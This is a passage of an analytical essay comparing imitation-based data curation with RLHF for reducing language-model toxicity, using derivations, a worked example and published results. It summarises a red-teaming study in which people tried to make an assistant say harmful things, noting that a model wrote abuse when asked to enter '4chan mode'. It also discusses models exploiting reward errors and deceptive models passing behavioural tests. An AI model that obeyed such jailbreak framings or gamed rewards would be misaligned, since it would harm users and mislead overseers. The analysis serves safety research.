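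Here $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1, and it differs from method to method. Conditional training aims for the distribution of replies given the "good" label, which by Bayes' rule is

$$\pi(y \mid x, \text{good}) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\,P(\text{good} \mid x, y)}{P(\text{good} \mid x)}.$$

If a reply gets the label exactly when its score is at most $\tau$, then $P(\text{good} \mid x, y)$ is always 0 or 1, and the two targets are the same. For RLHF the target is

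$$\pi_{\text{RLHF}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}.$$

To see why, solve this equation for $\log \pi_0$ and substitute the result into the KL penalty. The RLHF objective for one prompt then becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{RLHF}}).$$

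The first term on the right doesn't depend on the model being trained, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, that is, when the model equals the target. Korbak, Perez and Buckley interpret this as Bayesian inference, with the base model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

All three methods multiply the base model's probabilities by a weight and renormalize. The filter's weights are 0 and 1, while RLHF's are always positive, so RLHF can make a reply very rare but never impossible. If acceptable replies get a reward of 0 and toxic ones get $-c$, the RLHF target approaches the filter's as $c/\beta$ grows. Korbak, Perez and Buckley describe a strict ban on curse words as a target with 0/1 weights. (Their text prints the 0 and the 1 the wrong way round, but the intended meaning is clear from what follows.)

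An imitation method can also have the same target as RLHF. Suppose people label replies as good or bad with some randomness, so that a reply gets the "good" label with probability $\exp((r - r_{\max})/\beta)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. Conditional training on those labels then has exactly the RLHF target, although it only imitates labelled text. So we can't tell from the target alone whether a method is imitation or reward optimization.

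### A worked example

In this example, a base model can give only polite, blunt or toxic replies, the probabilities and rewards are invented, and $\beta = 0.5$. RLHF multiplies the probability of a polite reply by $e^2 \approx 7.39$, a blunt one by $e \approx 2.72$, and a toxic one by 1, then renormalizes. The filter removes only toxic replies.

| Prompt | Reply | Reward | Base model | Filter | RLHF |
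|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | polite | 1 | 0.70 | 0.737 | 0.876 |
| Ordinary | blunt | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.263 | 0.115 |
| Ordinary | toxic | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.008 |
| Hostile | polite | 1 | 0.05 | 0.250 | 0.234 |
| Hostile | blunt | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.750 | 0.259 |
| Hostile | toxic | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.507 |

After an ordinary prompt, the filter and RLHF both nearly eliminate toxic replies. RLHF also shifts probability from blunt to polite replies, while the filter leaves the ratio between them unchanged.

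After a hostile prompt, the ideal RLHF model still gives a toxic reply half the time. RLHF multiplies the odds of a polite reply over a toxic one by 7.39 whatever the prompt, and here those odds start at 1 to 16. To bring toxic replies below 1% with these rewards, a developer would have to lower $\beta$ to about 0.14 or use a reward model that puts a wider gap between toxic replies and the rest. A narrow gap may partly explain why RLHF barely changed GPT-3's toxicity in the InstructGPT experiments.

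A developer can't set $\beta$ to zero, because without the KL penalty the best possible model puts all its probability on the single text with the highest reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley call this failure distribution collapse, and they point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. In the example with an ordinary prompt, a model that always gave the polite reply would get a reward of 1 and incur a penalty of 0.178, for a total of 0.822. The untouched base model scores slightly higher, at 0.825, and the RLHF target scores 0.888.

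In practice, RLHF training may stop well before it reaches its target. *Conditioning Predictive Models* notes that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set distance from its starting point.

### Why filtered models fall short of the ideal

Even Welbl and colleagues' strictest filter left a lot of toxicity after hostile prompts, where the formula predicts that filtering beats RLHF. Classifier error explains only part of that toxicity. The formula assumes that the filter judges only the reply to a given prompt, whereas real filters judge whole documents.

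Suppose one document in 100 opens with an insult, and the replies are polite, blunt or toxic in the proportions of the hostile rows above. A filter that judged only the replies would keep a fifth of these documents, or two in every thousand in the corpus, and the model could learn from them how to answer abuse. A real filter would drop nearly all of them because they open with an insult. That would leave the model with almost no examples of hostile prompts, the gap that Meng and colleagues blamed for their weak results with filtered fine-tuning.

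In Korbak, Perez and Buckley's terms, the filter sets a suitable target, but the model fails to approximate it. Their theory treats each text as a single unit, so it doesn't predict how a model will respond to a kind of prompt it has rarely seen. The lack of hostile prompts in the filtered corpus is a plausible explanation for the failure, but no experiment seems to have isolated its effect. A direct test would add back only the removed documents in which someone answers abuse civilly, then check whether a model trained on the corpus is less toxic after hostile prompts.

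### The direction of the KL divergence

A training method also needs a measure of how far the model is from its target, and the value of KL divergence depends on its direction. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) compares the two directions for a target $\pi^*$. SFT on samples from $\pi^*$ minimizes the forward divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, and RLHF minimizes the reverse divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Both would be zero if the model matched the target exactly, but real networks don't, so the direction determines which errors training penalizes most.

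The filter's target contains no toxic replies. If a model matches it except that 10% of the model's replies are toxic, the forward divergence is $-\ln 0.9$, or 0.105 nats. With 1% toxic replies, it is 0.010 nats. The reverse divergence is infinite if the model produces any toxic replies at all, because the target gives them zero probability.

The forward and reverse divergences differ less when the target is softer. If 10% of a model's replies to the ordinary prompt are toxic and the RLHF target allows 0.8%, the forward divergence is 0.075 nats and the reverse divergence is 0.160 nats.

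*On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* (2025) uses this difference to explain why SFT on preferred answers does worse than RLHF, although in theory both should reach the same solution. Forward divergence pushes a model to cover every kind of answer in the data, so the model tends to give rare kinds too much probability. Reverse divergence lets the model concentrate on a few kinds of high-reward answer. This could matter for a dataset like the one Li and colleagues used, in which some of the preferred answers were toxic.

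Lambert adds that reverse divergence lets a model learn a new behaviour without disturbing its existing abilities. He is discussing how to preserve a model's knowledge, where this is an advantage. It could be a drawback for toxicity, because the ability to write abuse may also survive, as studies of the internals of DPO models suggest.

The direction of the divergence doesn't separate imitation from reward optimization either. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) points out that adversarial imitation, another way to learn from demonstrations, minimizes the reverse divergence. Korbak, Perez and Buckley cite a reward-based method, Generative Distributional Control, that minimizes the forward divergence and gets results comparable to RL with a KL penalty.

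They go further and credit RLHF's success to matching a target distribution rather than to maximizing reward, because RL without a KL penalty makes a model degenerate, while distribution matching works well without RL. Avoiding RL doesn't remove the need for a reward, though. Korbak explains in his thesis that both approaches rely on a scoring function.

### Learning from the model's own text

RLHF most clearly adds new text for the model to learn from, and in his thesis, Korbak attributes its effectiveness to this. The model keeps writing during training, which is called on-policy training, so the reward discourages the mistakes it is making at that stage. A filtered corpus can't adapt in this way because its contents are fixed in advance.

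A short derivation shows what a fixed corpus can still achieve. Let $R(y)$ be 1 for an acceptable reply and 0 for a toxic one, so that the expected reward is just the share of acceptable replies. For a given prompt, and using the fact that $u \ge 1 + \log u$ for any positive $u$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[R(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_0(y)} R(y)\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\big[R(y)\,(1 + \log \pi_\theta(y) - \log \pi_0(y))\big].$$

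On the right-hand side, only $\log \pi_\theta(y)$ depends on the model being trained, and it counts only for acceptable replies. Maximizing that side therefore means imitating the base model's acceptable replies. So imitating filtered text optimizes a reward indirectly, by raising a lower bound on it. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) derives a more general version of this bound.

*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), describing work by Qin and Springenberg, explains that the bound gets looser as the trained model moves away from the original, and it can become very loose. In the worked example, the ideal filtered model gives acceptable replies 100% of the time after either prompt. The bound guarantees 99.9% after the ordinary prompt but only 52% after the hostile one. Imitating filtered samples is thus a close substitute for reward optimization only when the base model is already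 mostly civil.

RLHF can also make bad samples less probable, whereas filtering only removes them from the training data. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains that learning from samples with negative rewards can make a model fail catastrophically. Leaving them out reduces training to a form of SFT that weights each sample by its reward, which is stable because the objective has an upper limit. Ordinary SFT is the special case in which every sample has a reward of 1 and the dataset never changes. The penalties in Coalson and colleagues' IF-Guide had a milder side effect, making the model worse at predicting ordinary web text.

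### Quark: imitation with a reward inside

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, built a method that makes it possible to test some of these ingredients separately. It resembles conditional training, but the model writes the training text itself:

1. The model writes continuations of a set of prompts, and Perspective scores them.
2. A program sorts all the continuations so far into five equal groups by score and gives each group its own label.
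3. The model trains on continuations from all five groups, each with its label in front. It uses the imitation objective plus a KL penalty for moving away from the original model.
4. The model writes new continuations with the best label as context, and the cycle repeats.

The team applied this to GPT-2 Large, using 85,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts for training and 10,000 non-toxic ones for testing. They compared it with PPO, which used the same reward, and with domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT), which here continued training the model with the imitation objective on non-toxic web text. They also tested the models on story-writing prompts from a different dataset. Lower perplexity, measured with a larger GPT-2 model, suggests more fluent text.

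| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Toxicity probability, story prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.527 | 0.520 | 0.610 | 11.3 |
| DAPT | 0.428 | 0.360 | 0.363 | 31.2 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 0.044 | 0.048 | 14.3 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 0.035 | 0.018 | 12.5 |

By Perspective's scores, imitating a fixed corpus of non-toxic text (DAPT) lowered toxicity probability by 31%, while optimizing a reward for low toxicity with PPO or Quark lowered it by more than 90%. If every prompt carried the same risk, these results would mean that 1.8% of DAPT's continuations were toxic, compared with 0.18% of PPO's.

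The real gap is probably smaller than the measured one, because Perspective was used both to reward PPO and Quark and to grade all the methods. Lu and colleagues also copied the DAPT scores from an earlier paper, so any change in Perspective since then could also have affected the comparison.

The Quark paper also reports pairwise human comparisons and says that raters found Quark's outputs less toxic than those of every other method, but its figures don't quite support this. On prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, raters judged Quark's text less toxic than DAPT's in 12% of comparisons and more toxic in another 12%, and the figures for PPO were the same. Against plain GPT-2, Quark won 21% to 7%. Toxic text is rare after non-toxic prompts, so comparing single outputs could easily miss a difference between the fine-tuned models. Still, these ratings are much weaker evidence than Perspective's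 scores that imitation is far behind. On the story prompts, raters did favour Quark over DAPT, by 16% to 10%.

Lu and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time and measured toxicity on a validation set. The full method had a toxicity probability of 0.035. This rose to 0.183 when the original GPT-2, rather than the latest version of the model being trained, wrote all the continuations. That version is close to ordinary conditional training, since the labelled text comes from a fixed source. It was still far less toxic than GPT-2, which scored 0.520 on the test set, but most of the remaining toxicity disappeared only when the model trained on its own latest continuations.

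Training on only the best of the five groups, with its label, lowered the figure further, to 0.014. But the text became much more repetitive, and the measure of distinct two-word sequences fell from 0.79 to 0.43. Training on the best group without labels gave a figure of 0.146. So the worse samples were useful as long as they were labeled as worse.

Quark matched PPO without any term that directly lowers the probability of a bad sample. Its KL penalty also measures divergence from the original model to the new one, while PPO's uses the reverse. So neither a direct penalty on bad samples nor the reverse KL divergence seems essential for low toxicity on this benchmark. Scoring the model's own new text seems to matter more, although Quark and PPO also had the advantage of training on prompts from the same benchmark.

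This suggests that, in practice, filtering and conditional training on a fixed corpus count as imitation, even when a classifier picks or labels the text, because nothing the model writes affects what it learns next. Quark counts as reward optimization, although its main training objective is maximum likelihood, and Lu and colleagues call it a reinforcement learning algorithm. The distinction also matters for the safety argument for imitation, which relies on how unlikely people are to do certain things. People wrote the documents in a filtered web corpus, but in Quark the model writes the continuations it learns from, so the argument no longer applies directly.

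### Picking the best of sixteen replies

A developer can also use a reward without training the language model on it. Welbl and colleagues did this when they chose among four outputs of their unfiltered model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley call this rejection sampling and treat it as another way to approximate the same kind of target, by discarding samples instead of changing the network.

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, compared this with RLHF at Anthropic. They recruited 324 crowdworkers to talk to an AI assistant and try to make it say obnoxious, offensive or harmful things. At each turn the workers saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. The assistant was one of four systems, each in three sizes from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters:

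- a base model with one example conversation in its prompt
- a base model with 14 example conversations that showed a helpful, honest and harmless assistant
- rejection sampling, in which the model with 14 examples wrote 16 replies and a reward model chose the two least harmful
- an RLHF model that started from the model with 14 examples and trained against the same reward model

The crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts. By their ratings of success, rejection sampling was the hardest system to attack at every size. The RLHF models became more resistant as they got larger, and at 52 billion parameters their replies had about the same harmlessness scores as those from rejection sampling. Sampling 16 replies from an imitator and choosing among them with a reward model could therefore match RLHF. The base model could already write harmless replies to hostile people, but selecting them required the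 reward.

In the worked example, 80% of the base model's replies to a hostile prompt were toxic. If it wrote 16 independent replies and a perfect judge picked one, the chosen reply would be toxic 2.8% of the time ($0.8^{16}$). Under the rules of this experiment, where the attacker sees two replies and takes the worse, this would rise to 14%. Both figures are far below the 51% that the RLHF target allows, though the comparison depends on the invented rewards.

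Good examples in the prompt did not help on their own. Systems with 14 example conversations were about as easy to attack as those with one, although the same team had previously found that such examples reduced toxicity on fixed test prompts. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts are less adversarial than a person in a conversation. Methods that put a "good" label or a polite instruction in the context may therefore look more effective than they are if they are tested only on fixed prompts.

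The harmlessness scores came from the reward model that both methods used, so they probably overstate how harmless both made the model. The crowdworkers' ratings avoid that problem, but people didn't agree very well about which attacks had succeeded (a kappa of 0.32 on the five-point scale). Rejection sampling also seemed to succeed partly by giving evasive answers. The study covered many kinds of harm besides abusive language. The RLHF model could still write abuse, and did so when the researchers asked it to enter "4chan mode".

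### Curating updates within PPO

Developers can also combine curation with reward optimization. In each round of ordinary PPO, the model learns from every sample it has just written. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Post-Training*, had it learn from only some of them. They first estimated the change to the model's parameters that would most increase the expected reward, a direction $\hat{g}_\star$. Each sample $i$ also pushes the parameters in some direction $g_i$. They computed

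$$s_i = \langle g_i, \hat{g}_\star \rangle,$$

which is negative when the two directions conflict, and left out the samples with negative values. In their main version, each layer of the network makes its own selection.

They tested this on GPT-Neo-2.7B with prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. One hate speech classifier supplied the reward and a different one judged the results, which avoids the most direct form of circular grading. Averaged over five runs, the layer-by-layer version ended with about a tenth of standard PPO's toxicity. It also reached standard PPO's step-80 reward about five times sooner. The advantage held under three other toxicity classifiers, though the team used no human raters for this test.

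In this experiment, the selection made the reward optimization more effective. The result isn't evidence that imitating curated text can match PPO, because the curated data came from the model's own samples and the reward determined which ones to keep. When Hu and colleagues instead selected samples by how well they agreed with PPO's usual training loss, the model still learned faster at first, but the advantage was gone by the end of training.

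## Whether base-model toxicity comes from the data or the objective

Premise 3 of the argument is that if imitating curated text makes a model as civil as human feedback does, the toxicity came from the original text and not the imitation objective. This doesn't follow, even if the first two premises are true, because it relies on a comparison in which both the text and the objective change.

### A two-by-two design

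A developer can change the text a model imitates, and can also choose whether to stop training after imitation or continue by optimizing a reward.

| | Imitation only | Imitation, then a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Raw text | Base model | Feedback training applied directly to a base model |
| Curated text | Filtering, labelling, or SFT on chosen text | Feedback training after any of these |

We isolate the effect of the text by comparing a base model with a model that imitated curated text, and the effect of the reward by comparing a base model with a copy of it that then trained on a reward. Premise 2 compares a model that imitated curated text with one trained on feedback. That comparison can show whether one method can substitute for the other, but not what caused the base model's toxicity.

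Five of the studies fill at least three of the four cells:

| Study and measure | Raw text, imitation | Curated text, imitation | Raw text, reward | Curated text, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, toxicity probability | 0.520 | 0.360 | 0.044 | not tested |
| Coalson and colleagues, expected maximum toxicity | 0.585 | 0.375 | 0.437 | not tested |
| Meng and colleagues, toxic continuations of Llama-7B | 23.0% | 21.9% | 15.2% | not tested |
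| Ouyang and colleagues, average toxicity score | 0.231 | 0.211 | not tested | 0.228 |
| Li, Chen and colleagues, toxicity score out of 100 | 46.1 | 31.2 | 13.0 | 29.7 |

The measures differ between rows, so figures are comparable only within a row. Coalson et al. and Li, Chen et al. used DPO, which optimizes a reward only implicitly. In the last row, "raw" means C4 with 10% 4chan posts and "curated" means C4 alone.

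Curated text lowered toxicity in every row when training ended with imitation, though the reduction that Meng and colleagues found could be chance. Adding a reward lowered toxicity in all four rows that kept the raw text. We can't say what share of the toxicity comes from the data and what share from the objective, because the two reductions can add up to more than 100%. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, curated text reduced the probability of toxicity by 31% and a reward reduced it by 92%.

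A base model's toxicity requires both toxic text and an objective that trains the model to imitate it. Eliminating the toxicity by removing the toxic text therefore doesn't show that the objective had no part in it. Lu and colleagues name both causes when they attribute undesirable behaviour to maximizing the likelihood of raw pretraining data.

Premise 3 is therefore false as written, but we can still make the weaker claim that the imitation objective passes on the toxicity in its training text and adds little of its own. Kenton and colleagues drew a similar distinction between bad data and a training process that would cause problems with any data.

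In the last row, the only complete one, the effect of adding 4chan posts depended on the objective. The posts raised toxicity by 14.9 points when training ended with imitation but lowered it by 16.7 points when DPO followed. This result comes from one preference dataset and 1-billion-parameter models, so it may not hold for other datasets or model sizes.

### The case for the data

How toxic a model is depends partly on the text it was trained on. Each stricter filter that Welbl and colleagues applied to the training text made their models less toxic after hostile prompts, and adding 4chan posts made models more toxic. The objective was the same throughout, so it can't explain these differences.

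Lu and colleagues report a similar result for sentiment. GPT-2 wrote positive continuations of neutral prompts 50% of the time. Further imitation training on positive text raised this to 77%, and training on negative text lowered it to 33%.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) gives evidence that pretraining data affects the actions a model chooses as well as its tone. The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about how AI systems behave, then gave them questions in which one action was misaligned, meaning contrary to what people want from an AI system. The standard base model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Adding synthetic documents about badly behaved AI raised this to 51%, while adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%.

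The improvement carried over to questions from textbooks, for which the researchers had written no matching documents, though these questions may still have resembled the others. Removing bad examples helped much less than adding good ones. According to the post *Pretraining on Aligned AI Data Dramatically Reduces Misalignment*, reducing text about misbehaving AI lowered the rate only to 31%. The differences shrank but persisted after post-training.

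Developers may already be acting on such results. *Claude is Now Alignment Pretrained*, a forum post by an advocate of the method, says that Anthropic now trains on documents in which an AI assistant does the right thing in morally difficult situations.

None of this evidence requires imitation to match RLHF, because whether the text matters and whether imitation is enough are separate questions. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, better text clearly reduced toxicity by Perspective's scores, but far less than PPO did. Imitation can also match RLHF without showing that the text matters. In the InstructGPT test without an instruction, SFT matched RLHF mainly because neither changed GPT-3 much. If curation and feedback both did nothing, premise 2 would be true, but we would learn nothing from it about the text.

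Korbak and colleagues seem to accept this separation. In a forum post about their paper, they argue that conditional training greatly reduces offensive text but in practice probably needs more feedback than RLHF to produce an assistant like ChatGPT. They suggest using it to reduce the amount of RLHF a model needs.

### Does imitation reward answering in kind?

One objection is that the objective itself makes a model continue a toxic prompt with more toxicity. Korbak and colleagues explain in their post that a good next-token predictor makes good decisions only when the good action is also the most likely continuation. Language models tend to follow buggy code with more buggy code and to agree with a user's opinion. Some of these failures get worse as models get better at prediction.

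The sentiment experiment supports the objection. After negative prompts, the model trained to imitate positive text wrote positive continuations only 14% of the time, compared with 43% for PPO and 47% for Quark. When the goal was negative text after positive prompts, the imitation model still wrote positive text 87% of the time, compared with 32% for PPO and 28% for Quark. The classifier that scored these results also supplied the reward, but human ratings showed a difference in the same direction. When positive text was the goal, raters judged Quark's text more positive than the imitation model's in 48% of comparisons and less positive in 12%. This gap is much clearer than the one in the toxicity ratings.

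However, imitation rewards continuing in kind only if that is what the training text does. If civil replies were as common after insults as after polite remarks, that is, if

$$P(\text{civil reply} \mid \text{hostile prompt}) = P(\text{civil reply} \mid \text{polite prompt}),$$

then a model that answered insults with insults would have a higher loss than one that stayed civil. Ordinary web text doesn't have this property, and filtering doesn't create it, but people can write text that does. The refusal dialogues that Maini and colleagues added to pretraining work this way for harmful requests.

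This reply relies on the curator to anticipate the situations in which a model will go wrong, which is hard. Feedback training on hostile prompts needs less foresight, because trainers can see the problems in the model's own bad answers.

### Does likelihood training keep rare toxic text?

The imitation objective also forces a model to assign some probability to any slur in its corpus. After filtering, this applies only to slurs the filter missed.

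If toxic text makes up a share $p$ of the corpus and the filter catches a share $\rho$ of it without removing anything else, the toxic share afterwards is

$$\frac{p(1-\rho)}{1-p\rho}.$$

For $p = 4.3\%$, as in WebText, and a filter that catches 90% of toxic text, this is 0.45%. An ideal RLHF model whose reward came from the same classifier would do no better, however large the penalty for toxic text, because the classifier would give the toxic text it missed the same reward as clean text. For perfectly trained models, the classifier's errors affect toxicity more here than the choice between likelihood and reward does.

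Real models also give some probability to text they have never seen, and filtering the training data can't remove this probability. A reward can reduce it, but only for outputs that come up during training and that the reward model recognizes as bad. A faulty reward can make outputs worse, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that penalizing KL divergence from an ordinary imitator prevents this. They propose replacing the principle "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I *mightn't* do". The reference model would be an imitator that asks a human for help when it is uncertain.

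### Whose values does the model learn?

Raw web text doesn't indicate which parts a model should copy, so people have to decide. For toxicity, they usually decide with a classifier fitted to human ratings, and a simple reward model is the same kind of classifier. Supporters of value learning, in which a system infers what people value and then optimizes for it, could therefore cite the success of curated imitation as evidence for their approach.

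Young (2026), in *If It's Nice, Do It Twice*, makes the connection explicit. Young proposes training a model on a filtered corpus, having it filter the corpus again according to a written constitution, and repeating. In one version, the model compares pairs of documents and gives more weight to the ones it prefers. Young describes this as "offline RLAIF on documents". (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model makes the comparisons instead of people.)

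The process must eventually stop, because each round can only remove documents. If every round removes a fraction $q$ of the remaining harmful text, the share left after $n$ rounds is $(1-q)^n$, so five rounds at 50% would leave about 3%. Young says the filter doesn't need to improve for this to work, but a filter that kept making the same mistakes would find nothing new in the second round, so each new model must at least flag some harmful text that earlier ones missed. Young reports no experiments and acknowledges that the final corpus can only be as good as the constitution. The method guarantees only that the last model would remove nothing more from its training text, which may still not reflect human values.

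The objection is right about where the values come from, but curated imitation only infers values, whereas value learning also optimizes for them. Korbak and colleagues defend conditional training on this basis. They expect a model that imitates highly scored text to exploit errors in the scores less than one trained to maximize the scores. Unlike in RLHF, the model also can't influence its training data.

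Curation doesn't always need a learned model of values. The values behind Solaiman and Dennison's 80 answers still came from the curators, but people could read both the written positions and the answers directly. Young similarly favours curation because auditors know how to sample and check documents but can't yet check a neural network that way.

### Harms that are harder to label

Both a classifier and the people who train it can often recognize an insult from a single sentence. Success with toxicity may therefore be weak evidence of success with deception or other harms that are hard to label.

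The forum post *How to Control an LLM's Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)* is optimistic about this problem. (P(doom) is informal shorthand for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) The post's author points out that Korbak and colleagues chose three simple behaviours with classifiers that are accurate and inexpensive to run. Extending conditional training to deceit would require a classifier that finds sentences in which a person deceives others or recommends doing so. The author thinks this is much easier than catching a superintelligent AI in a lie, because the people who wrote the training text weren't trying to fool the classifier.

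That is a real advantage, but a classifier that sees only a sentence can't tell a lie from an honest mistake, because the two can use exactly the same words and differ only in what the writer believed. It would need the surrounding text or outside facts, and often even those wouldn't be enough. According to the post, the method also probably won't cover new kinds of bad behaviour invented by a system more capable than people, and skilled attackers may still get around it.

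The best training method can differ even between harms that are easy to detect. In red-teaming tests by Korbak and colleagues, unlikelihood training was the most robust method against toxic output but the least robust against leaks of personal information. On their third task, writing code that follows Python's style rules, filtering produced more compliant code than conditional training did. If the ranking of methods changes among three easily detected problems, we shouldn't expect it to carry over to deception.

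*Alignment Pretraining* is more encouraging because its largest effect came from adding text about good behaviour rather than from detecting bad behaviour. But it measured which action a model chose when asked, and a deceptive model could choose the right one.

### Reward-trained models also follow their targets

If a base model is toxic because of the text it imitates, a feedback-trained model should likewise produce whatever it is rewarded for. The sentiment experiment shows this by changing only the reward. After neutral prompts, PPO produced positive text 94% of the time when rewarded for positive text and 4% of the time when rewarded for negative text. InstructGPT's toxic answers when told to be biased are a similar case, since labelers had rewarded obedience.

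Most people would blame this on the choice of reward rather than on reinforcement learning itself. The same standard applied to imitation favours the weaker claim about the data, since a base model trained on abusive text also had the wrong target. The two objectives still aren't interchangeable, because PPO moved sentiment much further than imitation did, in both directions. A badly chosen reward could therefore also do more damage than badly chosen text.

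### Two readings of conditional training

Conditional training is hard to place in the two-by-two design. Korbak and colleagues blame imitation for the toxicity and conclude from their results that developers should "move beyond imitation learning". In their post they go further and call maximum likelihood the wrong objective. Yet they also argue there that conditional training has a safety advantage because the finished model still predicts web text and imitates a non-offensive part of it.

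*How to Control an LLM's Behavior* develops the second reading, describing a base model as able to simulate many kinds of writer, with the prompt determining which one appears. In this view, the "good" label restricts the choice to writers who behave well. One of the researchers reported in a comment that the models tended to write toxic text after the "bad" label, which is consistent with this view.

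The two readings differ mainly in what they call the objective. Filtering shows how easily the terms overlap. We can describe it as ordinary imitation of a smaller corpus, or, as Korbak and colleagues do, as a new objective that counts good documents and ignores the rest. More generally, if an objective gives each document $x$ in a fixed corpus a weight $w(x)$ that is never negative, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\big[w(x)\log \pi_\theta(x)\big] = W\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_w}\big[\log \pi_\theta(x)\big], \qquad P_w(x) = \frac{w(x)P(x)}{W},$$

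where $W$ is the average weight. The left side looks like a change of objective and the right side like a change of data, but they are the same training. The rewriting fails when some weights are negative, because no corpus contains a negative number of copies of a document. It also fails for unlikelihood training, which uses a different function of the probability, and the corpus is no longer fixed when the model learns from its own new text.

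By this test, conditional training is imitation, because it maximizes the ordinary likelihood of a fixed, labelled corpus.

This reading also gives a guarantee for the opening sentence. The same comment says that only about the safest 5% of sentences were labelled good. For a perfect imitator, Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(x \mid \text{good}) = \frac{P(x)\,P(\text{good} \mid x)}{P(\text{good})} \le \frac{P(x)}{0.05} = 20\,P(x).$$

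The label can make any opening sentence at most 20 times as likely as it was in the original text, so a sentence that people almost never write stays rare. RLHF has no such fixed limit. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.05$, its ideal target could in principle make a very rare sentence up to $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, times as likely. Korbak and colleagues make a related point when they compare conditional training to quantilization, which chooses at random from the best few percent of possible actions instead of always taking the best one.

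### Toxicity in the debate about safe imitation

In the larger dispute, base-model toxicity is weaker evidence against imitation than it first appears. Cohen and Hutter argue that a good imitator won't do what humans have never done. People often insult each other, so by this argument we should expect an imitator of web text to do so too.

Krueger worries that a model might learn to plan optimally by imitating human plans. Cohen and Hutter reply that no human starts a plan by taking over the world to make sure it succeeds, so a capable predictor should be able to distinguish human planning from optimal planning. The toxicity experiments don't test this, since a model can write a polite or an abusive sentence without planning anything.

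The experiments are more relevant to another objection. A commenter discussing Cohen and Hutter's paper argues that we can't say what an imitator would do with total power over humanity, because we have no data on what a person would do with it. A commenter on the earlier post *Just Imitate Humans?* also worries that people, and therefore imitations of them, may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances.

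A filtered corpus contains few examples of how polite people respond to abuse. Developers can fill that gap by writing civil replies to insults. The same problem is harder to solve on a larger scale, because nobody can collect demonstrations from people who hold total power over humanity.
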